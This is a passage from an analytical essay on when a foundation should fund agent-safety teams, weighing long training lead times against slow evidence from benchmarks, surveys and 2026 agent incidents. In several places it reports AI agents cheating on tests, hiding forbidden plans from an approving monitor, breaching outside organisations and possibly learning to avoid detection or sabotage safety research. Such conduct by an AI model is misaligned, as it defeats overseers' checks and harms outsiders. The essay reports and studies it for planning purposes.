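A funder who waits for clear evidence is especially exposed to this problem. The evidence may come from a serious incident involving agents, which would make a developer more likely to restrict its strongest model. The funder would then be trying to hire an AI workforce just as access became harder to get. Older models would still be useful, and a foundation could arrange access in advance, but doing so also takes time and trust.

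A wider slowdown would have a more mixed effect. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down. If it did, capable AI researchers would arrive later than the savers expect. The most dangerous agents would probably arrive later too, which would leave more time to train people.

### Checking the work

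The agents in Chen and colleagues' study sometimes cheated even though they knew the rules. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that approved its code. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

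A wrong answer is easier to catch when the researcher knows in advance what success looks like. For example, Chen and colleagues could test each fix on questions the agents had never seen. When results are harder to check, people have to judge the research itself, and they may judge it wrongly and accept an AI researcher's errors. Many questions in agent safety are like this, such as whether a group of agents will remain stable in conditions that nobody has tested. A model might also have reasons to do this work badly, since it may be designing restrictions on itself or its successors.

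Cotra described the resulting choice in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. People can check everything the AI systems produce, which slows progress, or stop checking, which gives those systems the power to take over. She is still fairly optimistic and hopes that each generation of AI systems can help people control the next.

AI systems could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using them on experimental problems to test and improve ways of evaluating AI research, including methods for detecting models that scheme against their developers. This use of AI labour is promising because an experimenter can plant known errors and count how many a checker finds. But somebody still has to judge whether the planted errors resemble the ones that matter. A foundation that waits to buy AI labour will need experienced people for this,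 and on present evidence it cannot train them much faster than before.

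## When evidence about agents arrives and how fast people act on it

Long lead times would matter less if clear evidence about agents came early. The foundation in the earlier example has until month 6 to start building its team, and by then it would like to know how much of the world's work agents will do and how they are likely to fail. In 2026, a foundation could follow surveys of how many firms use agents, tests of what agents can do, and reports of agents causing harm. Most of these came out months after the events they described.

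### How much each signal says about the future

A signal helps the foundation choose between a services world and an agentic world only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts this exactly:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal in an agentic world ÷ chance of the signal in a services world)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the signal should not change the odds, however striking it looks. The table gives invented probabilities for a foundation that initially considers the two worlds equally likely. The first three observations resemble events in 2026.

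| Observation | Chance in an agentic world | Chance in a services world | Likelihood ratio | Belief in an agentic world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more large firms use agents | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Agents finish longer tasks in tests | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Agents harm outsiders during tests or training | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Ordinary firms let agents act for days without approving what they do | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |

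Multiplying the first three ratios gives 3.2, which would raise the foundation's belief to 76%. That is too high because better models contributed to all three observations, so the foundation would partly be counting the same evidence three times.

Adoption has a low ratio because of what counts as an agent, even though it looks like the most direct evidence. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and early June. Among firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents, the stage after experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller firms the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined an agent as a system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. Software that reads an insurance claim, looks up the policy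 and drafts a decision for a clerk would meet that definition, and it would also fit easily into Drexler's services world.

Other answers suggest that most firms do not yet depend on agents. Across firms of all sizes, 47% were scaling chatbots and only about 20% were scaling agents. No more than 12% reported scaling agents in any one business function, such as IT or marketing. The share that credited AI with any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025. None of this is good evidence for a services world either, since firms often take years to reorganize around a new technology.

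An annual survey can also be slow to show a sudden change. McKinsey published the results in August, two to three months after people answered. If firms began handing over much more work in mid-June, and McKinsey keeps the same schedule, the change will first appear in the results published in August 2027.

Capability tests have a low ratio for a different reason. They can show that an agent can finish a long job, but in a services world a customer might order the same job, check the result and pay for it. Whether firms let agents act without that check depends on trust, law and cost as well as ability.

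Incidents are even weaker evidence about which world is coming, because AI companies will train and test agents in either. They are much better evidence about how agents fail. METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack greatly weakened an objection skeptics could make before July, that the evidence for collective failures came mostly from small simulations, such as the one in which language models emptied a lake of fish. This is true even for someone who still expects a services world.

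### Why test results lag behind the models

The best-known capability measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can finish, not how long it can safely run without supervision. Agents that succeed usually work several times faster than people.

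METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(task length)

The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the horizon is the task length at which a = b × log(task length). To locate that point well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest ones and METR has to extrapolate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

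Long tasks are scarce partly because someone has to do them to measure how long they take. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them would take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Paying three professionals to attempt each of thirty 40-hour tasks would require 3,600 hours of work, or about two years of one person's working time, and some of the attempts would fail.

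Cheating by the models makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
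|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It could still judge, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. So a funder can learn something from METR's overall judgement even when the horizon estimate is nearly useless.

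METR needed time to build harder tests, and it published its new results on 20 November, 28 weeks after posting its 16-hour warning. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, the horizon would have roughly tripled during the 28 weeks.

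In the open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This matters for anyone planning to replace researchers with AI. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings agree with Kirgis and colleagues' results, which came from a different kind of task.

At least one group besides METR is running out of difficult questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. The larger number of near-perfect scores made the usual curve a poorer fit.

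How much these faults matter depends on what a funder wants from the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that shift corresponds to about five months, so a funder's estimate of when agents will reach a given horizon could be five months early or late for this reason alone. That error is tolerable when the lead time is two years, but serious for a funder who plans to start at the last possible moment.

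The trend may also mean less than it appears to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was probably less impressive than it looked, but the more recent progress came in a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

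People who know the tests well have also underestimated AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that the software engineering forecasts she made on 14 January for 2026 seemed much too conservative to her within about a month.

### How agents do on real work

Ramez Naam, a critic of the fastest forecasts, thinks the benchmarks have led people to overestimate agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about agents inside their own companies. Naam finds that agents there manage much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing.

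OpenAI's figures support his claim about the level. In October, its agents completed on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours. Even the strictest scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol in June gave a horizon about four times as long. METR's own account implies a difference of this kind, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas real work depends on colleagues, old code and unstated requirements.

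But the same completion rates rose quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Naam has shown that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do at work, but not that agents will stay limited to short jobs.

This is close to the fourth observation in the first table, since it concerns whether agents finish real work without help. OpenAI has excellent access to agents and strong reasons to use them, yet its people still supervise them closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Success varies by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that serves models to users. Such figures currently come from the companies that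 sell the agents. If firms elsewhere published them too, a funder would learn more from them than from another survey of how many firms use agents.

### A year to confirm a faster trend

Outside researchers can sometimes study a company from the inside. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they found benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. The public got this independent estimate about 13 months after the acceleration began.

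Some of that delay is hard to avoid. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year on the capability index that METR used. That is 1.9 times the old trend of about 15 points a year, so the gap between them grows by just over one point a month. Some models that look like versions of the same underlying system differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so for the first few months a faster trend would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

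Even after a year, the scores are open to more than one interpretation. According to dprkay, the data fit quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still a substantial acceleration, but a funder who extrapolated from it would expect a given capability somewhat later than METR's figure implies.

Readers could check only part of the work. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this material could help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report was missing too much, and Cotra, who agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as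 a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

The report nevertheless changed many people's minds, and several prominent forecasters brought forward the dates by which they expect dangerous AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether anyone really needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, and argues that many of the updates should have come months earlier. Independent confirmation is still useful, because the companies benefit commercially from looking fast. But a funder who insists on it should plan for the delay.

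### The incidents of 2026

Disclosure lag is the time between an incident and the public learning of it. The table covers five incidents involving AI agents, with "unclear" where no clear date is available.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Disclosure | First known response | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Halt to some evaluations and training, announced 31 August | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
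| Google's test of Gemini | May | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it | Unclear | 13 to 22 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unclear | 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July | 3 to 5 days |
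| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI stopped the run | At most 5 days |

The median delay across the five cases is 84 days, or 12 weeks. This figure is imprecise because there are few cases and they don't all measure quite the same thing. The Medicare date, for example, is when the government learned of the incident. The range is more informative. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems and told the public within days, while Australia's government learned about the Medicare incident only after 12 weeks, so having an outside victim does not guarantee quick disclosure.

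The true lags are probably longer, since the table can include only incidents that became public. A September incident with a four-month lag would still have been secret at the end of November. Publication dates can also be uncertain. A link to OpenAI's brief report on the 19 July breach of its own research systems appeared on dprkay's page in November, but OpenAI may have published the report earlier.

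Understanding an incident also takes time after it is disclosed. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. This shows that such a failure can happen, but a research director couldn't tell from it whether to hire people to study the models or people to build better test environments. After the Hugging Face attack, it took about six weeks for OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to publish detailed reports, which came out on 26 August. If an incident were disclosed after the median lag and then took another six weeks to analyse, a funder would understand it about four months after it happened.

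At least four of the five incidents happened during testing or training. A skeptic can reasonably argue that developers deliberately put agents in unusual situations at those stages, and that some of the incidents reflect careless test design more than dangerous products. The agents still harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. But the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, where far more people will encounter them.

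Fewer reported incidents in 2027 would not clearly be good news, because they could mean that safety has improved, that companies disclose less, or that agents hide more. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. It added that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. The likelihood ratio between these explanations may be close to 1, in which case the drop in reports would barely help a funder choose between them.

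### What companies did within weeks

The response to these incidents is a partial test of the wait-and-see approach. If Hanson's argument is right, people with resources should move quickly once a danger becomes concrete, and in some ways they did.

OpenAI acted to contain its agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Within five days of the incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. By the end of September, Reuters had relayed a report that OpenAI had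 shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Companies could do all this quickly because stopping requires authority more than new knowledge. Pauses also give researchers extra time, but the early ones gave very little, since a two-week pause makes up for only two weeks of a 24-month lead time. The September pause had no fixed end, but OpenAI's researchers kept working with agents. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose by 62% from September to October, to $2,400. The researchers may have used models that the pause did not cover.

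Reassigning staff took somewhat longer but was still fast. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, about a quarter as many people as McAleese counted in technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. The engineers were not safety researchers and mostly did not need to be, since securing a test environment uses skills that many of them already had.

OpenAI's figures concern research more directly. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. The company says growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident, as new hires joined and researchers moved from other subjects. McAleese's counts suggest slower growth for the field as a whole, at 26% a year on the highest estimate.

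OpenAI's increase is the best evidence from 2026 in favour of waiting, though it has limits. More than half of the period came before the July attack, so the incident explains only part of the increase. OpenAI's headline figure does not separate new hires from transfers, and workweeks measure time spent rather than results. A researcher who moved to safety in August added to the total at once, whatever she had achieved by September. If the findings on pivots apply to her, her first results will depend a good deal on how close her old subject was to safety.

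Independent investigators also moved quickly. METR and Redwood could publish on the attack within six weeks largely because they had spent years building their staff beforehand. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic likewise depended on trust it had built through earlier assessments. A funder who had refused to support either group until agents caused a serious incident would have had no one ready to investigate it.

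Some outside access did expand. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. This access still depended on company policy, while requirements for independent audits were developing only slowly in state laws, Congress and agreements with the White House.

### What had not appeared by the end of November

Four and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face, no developer seems to have published a tested method for keeping large groups of capable agents from acting together against their instructions. Companies may have improved their private safeguards, and OpenAI has said it will resume the paused work only when it is confident in additional safeguards. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not yet know" how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned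 with human intentions. That problem is larger than containing agents in a test, but research on it depends partly on progress in containment.

The lack of a useful method so far does not show that companies are failing. Even for prompt injection, it took 17 months to get from research to a first, weak defence in a product, and 17 months from July 2026 is December 2027. A useful method should arrive well before then, perhaps by the middle of 2027, if money and alarm can greatly shorten the process, but 2027 may end without one if the necessary experiments must be done one after another.

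No foundation appears to have announced a large programme on agent safety in response to the incidents by the end of November. This is weak evidence that outside groups received little new money, because funders often publish grants months after making them and some may have quietly enlarged existing programmes. Even a grant signed in September would mostly have paid for recruitment by the end of November. The visible growth in staff happened inside companies, so it probably did little for research on how different companies' agents interact.

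The response cannot have produced any new senior researchers yet, however much anyone spent. A software engineer who decided to change fields because of the July attack might have begun retraining in September. By the earlier estimates, she would be running experiments for someone else by about February 2027 and leading a project between September 2027 and September 2028. She would be unlikely to be choosing a team's research questions before 2030.

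## How to calculate the cost of waiting

The foundation in the running example expects clear evidence in month 12, needs a team in month 30, and takes 24 months to build one. With a few more numbers, it can compare the cost of a late team with the cost of an unnecessary one. All the inputs here are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

### The rule

Suppose the foundation is considering a $20 million programme of agent-safety work. It can commit the money now, or wait for the evidence and commit only if an agentic world is coming. In an agentic world, it pays the $20 million either way, so only the delay matters to the comparison. In a services world, if it committed early, it loses whatever part of the money has no other use.

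| | Agentic world | Services world |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | No avoidable delay | Loses the part of the cost that has no other use |
| Wait for evidence | Lacks the team for the months of delay | Loses nothing |

The foundation should commit now if the expected harm from the delay is greater than the expected waste from committing too early.

To calculate the delay, let E be the month when the evidence arrives, L the lead time, and T the month when the foundation needs the team. If the foundation waits, the team is ready in month E + L. If it commits now, the team is ready in month L but has nothing urgent to do before month T, so the delay runs from the later of those two months:

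D = E + L − max(T, L), or 0 if this is negative

When T is later than L, D is the number of months from the latest start date to the arrival of the evidence. When the latest start date has already passed, D equals E, because every month of waiting is then a month without the team.

Let p be the probability of an agentic world, d the harm that the team would prevent in a month, c the cost of the programme, and s its salvage share, the part of the commitment that keeps its value if the expected risk does not appear. The foundation should commit now if:

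p·d·D > (1 − p)(1 − s)c

The lead times come from the earlier estimates for retraining, research agendas and organizations, and E from the delays in the evidence about agents.

### The foundation's numbers

Suppose the foundation thinks the two worlds are equally likely, so p is 0.5. Suppose also that half of its spending would keep its value in a services world, so s is 0.5. The expected waste from committing now is then 0.5 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $5 million.

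With E = 12, L = 24 and T = 30, D is 12 + 24 − 30 = 6 months. The expected harm from waiting is 0.5 × 6 × d, or 3d, so the foundation should commit now if d exceeds $1.67 million a month. If the foundation needs the team in month 18 instead, the team will be late either way. It will be ready in month 24 if the foundation commits now and in month 36 if it waits, so D is 12 months and the threshold falls to $0.83 million a month.

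If the lead time is 12 months and T is 30, a foundation that waits has its team in month 24, with six months to spare. The foundation loses nothing by waiting, so it should wait no matter how harmful it expects agents to be.

Using an average lead time can hide the cost of waiting. If the foundation knew that the team would take 18 months, evidence in month 12 would arrive just in time. But if the team is equally likely to take 12 or 24 months, the delay is either zero or 6 months, for an average of 3 months, and the threshold is $3.33 million. The chance of finishing early doesn't offset the chance of finishing late, because the foundation gains nothing from having the team before it needs it.

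The rule also leaves out what the money could earn while the foundation waits. If the foundation could earn 5% on its $20 million during the year of waiting, committing now would cost it $1 million in either world, and the threshold would rise from $1.67 million to $2 million. If its investments doubled, the threshold would be $8.3 million. MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving depends partly on returns of that sort, but a funder who expects ordinary returns can mostly ignore the correction.

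### Late evidence and the wrong kind of team

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the evidence doesn't arrive until month 24, perhaps because a company keeps an incident secret. In that case, the delay would be 18 months instead of 6. The average delay is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 = 9.6 months, so the threshold falls from $1.67 million to $1.04 million.

That figure assumes that the foundation waits for evidence however long it takes. It could instead decide now to commit in month 12 if no evidence has arrived by then. The delay in an agentic world would then never exceed 6 months, but the foundation would sometimes commit in a services world before learning that it was in one. If the absence of evidence by month 12 doesn't make either world more likely, the threshold for committing immediately becomes $1.17 million. The deadline makes waiting slightly more attractive because it limits the damage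 when evidence is late.

The foundation might also build the wrong team. It might train people to contain a single capable agent, for example, and then discover that the serious failures come from large groups of agents. Call the probability of this w, and leave the late evidence out. Early work now helps only if an agentic world arrives and the work suits the agents in it. Otherwise the foundation loses the part of the money without another use. It should commit now if:

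p(1 − w)·d·D > (1 − s)c(1 − p + p·w)

With w at 50%, the left side is 1.5d and the right side is $7.5 million, so the threshold rises to $5 million a month. Halving p would give the same threshold, because work on the wrong agents is as wasteful here as work on agents that never arrive.

This probably undervalues early work, because a team trained for the wrong kind of agent still knows how to run experiments and work together. If the foundation could redirect the team within 18 months of the evidence in month 12, the team would be ready by month 30, and committing early would prevent the delay in either kind of agentic world. The threshold would then be $2.5 million. The histories of prompt injection and interpretability give some support to the idea that a team can be redirected, since testing methods and people outlasted particular attacks and tools.

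The table changes one thing at a time from the original example.

| Change | Delay (months) | Commit now if a month without the team costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | $1.67m |
| Team needed in month 18 | 12 | $0.83m |
| Lead time of 12 months | 0 | No amount |
| 25% chance of an agentic world | 6 | $5m |
| 75% chance of an agentic world | 6 | $0.56m |
| No salvage | 6 | $3.33m |
| 80% salvage | 6 | $0.67m |
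| 30% chance of evidence only in month 24 | 9.6 on average | $1.04m |
| 50% chance of the wrong kind of team | 6 | $5m |

### The harm from a month without the team

The hardest input to estimate is d, the harm that the foundation's team would prevent in a month, which is far smaller than the harm agents do. If an AI company would have fixed the problem anyway, the team prevents only the harm that would otherwise have occurred before the company fixed it. This is one reason d may be lower for prompt injection than for failures among different companies' agents.

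Judging whether d exceeds the threshold is easier than estimating d. A threshold of $1.67 million a month is $20 million a year. If agents caused $2 billion of harm a year, the team would have to prevent 1% of it to meet the threshold. Someone who knows the field can form an opinion about whether a good team could do that, even if they couldn't defend a precise value of d.

The exercise is less useful when the harm includes a possible catastrophe. Suppose the foundation values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion. The team's work would then reach the threshold if each month of it cut the probability of catastrophe by one in six million. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from zero, or from one a hundred times larger. A funder that mainly cares about catastrophe will learn more from examining D and w, because it can at least collect evidence about whether the team would be late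 and whether it would work on the right thing.

Treating every month as equally valuable is a simplification too. If governments were going to settle the testing standards for agents in month 30, a team that arrived in month 36 could miss its best chance to influence them, which would be a much greater loss than six ordinary months. But a team that arrives late may lose little if agents are still doing minor jobs.

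### When the foundation needs the team

The date of need depends on forecasts, and good forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI development, expects rapid change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of agents' time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the limit of METR's tests at the time, seven doublings would bring the horizon to about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. Agents would reach that point between September and December 2028, which is month 21 to 24 if month 0 is December 2026.

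The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, when artificial general intelligence would exist. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. A foundation that expected to need a team in 2050 could start in 2048 and still have it in time.

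The two forecasts are for different events. An agent with a working-year horizon succeeds half the time on self-contained test tasks of that length, whereas the panel's definition requires AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that agents could need a great deal of safety work long before they meet the panel's standard, so the panel's dates are too late to use as T, even if they are accurate. The working-year date may be too early, because firms may not trust agents with a year's work while agents finish it only some of the time.

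The foundation doesn't need to settle most of this. With a lead time of 24 months and evidence in month 12, waiting delays the team's help by 12 months if the foundation needs the team by month 24, and doesn't delay it if the need arises in month 36 or later. The foundation therefore doesn't need to distinguish month 3 from month 24, or 2030 from 2050. It can reinterpret p as the probability that an agentic world will need the team by month 24, and treat a team that would stand ready for many years as wasted. This ignores needs that arise between months 24 and 36, for which the delay is between zero and 12 months.

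Someone who largely accepts the faster forecast might put this probability at 50%, which gives a threshold of $0.83 million a month. Someone closer to the panel might put it at 5%, which raises the threshold to $15.8 million. A foundation that trusts both views equally should use the average probability, 27.5%. Its threshold is then $2.2 million, much closer to the figure for the faster forecast. A modest chance that the need is near can therefore be enough to justify starting, if d is reasonably large.

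### Why waiting has a value

Economists have studied this choice for firms and governments. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can't restore the park after building the canal, but if it waits, it can still build later. It should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, because building gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

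McDonald and Siegel calculated the margin for a project whose value rises and falls at random:

value at which to invest = cost × ε ÷ (ε − 1)

Here ε is a number above 1 that shrinks as the project's value becomes more volatile. For example, ε is 2 if the interest rate is 2%, the project's value isn't expected to grow, and yearly changes in that value have a standard deviation of about 14%. The investor should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost. When the project is worth exactly its cost, it's too early to start, but the right to start later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. Doubling the variance raises the required value to 2.6 times the cost.

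The foundation's programme also has an option value. Suppose the team would be useful for 60 months in an agentic world. Compared with never starting, committing now has an expected benefit of 30d and an expected cost of $15 million, so it is worthwhile if d exceeds $0.5 million. But committing now is better than waiting for the evidence only if d exceeds $1.67 million. If d is between those figures, a funder who asks only whether the grant would do more good than harm will commit now, when it should wait.

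McDonald and Siegel add that waiting would have no value if the investor could always recover the cost. In the foundation's rule, the expected waste is likewise zero when the salvage share is 100%.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz 2004) explains why firms can often afford to wait. Ben Bernanke had argued in 1983 that a firm's willingness to invest now depends on how bad the possible bad news is, and not on how good the good news might be. If good news comes, a firm that waited can invest immediately and then earn as much as one that invested earlier. Waiting loses it only the low profits it would have made before the good news, and it pays the investment cost later or not at all. It should invest now if those lost profits exceed what it would save by delaying or avoiding the cost.

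This argument holds only if the firm can start earning as soon as it invests. The foundation can't have a team as soon as it funds one. If it learns in month 12 that agents are dangerous, it still won't have a team until month 36, and the more dangerous they are, the more it loses in the meantime. The size of the danger therefore matters to the decision when the lead time is long enough.

### Long construction times

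*Investment Lags* (Bar-Ilan and Strange, 1996) adds such a delay to a model of investment. As *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) describes the model, a fixed period has to pass between the investment and the first revenue. Greater uncertainty about demand can then make a firm invest sooner, whereas the usual result is that it makes the firm wait longer.

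*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) calculates the effect for an electricity company. Demand grows unpredictably, by an average of 350 megawatts a year. Each kilowatt of unmet demand costs the company $250 a year, and each idle kilowatt costs $100. The paper compares a power station that takes one year to build with one that takes eight.

When Bar-Ilan and colleagues assumed a one-year lag and raised the standard deviation of yearly demand from 10 to 450 megawatts, the company started its next station about a year later on average, as McDonald and Siegel would predict. It also built a larger station, partly to make up for the delay. With an eight-year lag, the same increase in uncertainty made the company start slightly earlier and build slightly smaller. This reversal was modest, and the more important result may be that uncertainty hardly affected the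 decision with the longer lag.

A company that can build instantly never has to run short, because it can add capacity when demand rises. Its only risk is being stuck with a station it doesn't need, and more uncertainty increases that risk. When building takes eight years, demand may also rise sharply before a new station is ready. More uncertainty then increases the risk of a shortage as well as the risk of an idle station, so the added reason to start building roughly cancels the added reason to wait.

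Bar-Ilan and colleagues also proved that if the company doesn't discount future costs, the two risks cancel exactly once the lag exceeds a certain length. The company should then follow the plan it would make if it knew demand would grow at its average rate. With their figures, that length is only about ten months. If a shortage cost one-tenth as much as idle capacity, the lag would have to exceed seven years. So the result gives little support to someone who thinks an idle team costs much more than a missing one.

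Later work has qualified this conclusion. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model exactly. He found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short, but that when the lag is long, some uncertainty encourages it and a great deal discourages it. According to Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, the usual discouraging effects of uncertainty and long lags reverse when a project is reversible enough or its value is growing fast enough. The need for agent-safety work may well be growing fast, but how much of the work is reversible depends on the specialty.

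The models also assume that the investor knows the probabilities, but no foundation knows p. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) studied an investor who judges a project by the worst of several plausible sets of probabilities. A lag alone made the investor start sooner if the payoff was growing. With enough doubt about the probabilities as well, she started later than an investor with no lag or doubt, because she expected the payoff to grow slowly during the lag.

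For a safety funder, the worst case might equally be that agents spread quickly and nobody is ready. One way to weigh the two fears evenly is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. If the foundation commits and a services world arrives, its regret is the $10 million it loses. If it waits and an agentic world arrives, its regret is 6d. It should therefore commit if 6d exceeds $10 million, or if d exceeds about $1.67 million. This rule doesn't require a probability, but here it gives the same threshold the foundation got by assuming that p was 0.5.

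### Stopping partway

In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, the firm can abandon a project before completing it, and Jeon and Nishihara identify this as part of the reason for starting early. A firm that has started can stop and limit its loss if prospects get worse, and is already partway through construction if they improve.

The foundation gains a lot from being able to stop. Suppose it spends the $20 million evenly over 24 months. If the evidence in month 12 points to a services world, the foundation can stop after spending only $10 million, half of which keeps its value. The expected waste falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the threshold falls from $1.67 million to $0.83 million.

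The team's own work might also produce the evidence sooner. In a conference paper, the economist Eberly and a co-author discuss drug trials, where a company can learn whether a drug works only by paying to test it. In such cases, uncertainty favours investing sooner, because each investment also provides information about whether to continue. If the foundation's team could establish by month 6 that agents would remain marginal, the foundation would have spent $5 million by then, and the threshold would fall to about $0.42 million. A small team could well find out whether a particular failure is real, though probably not how much the world's firms will trust agents.

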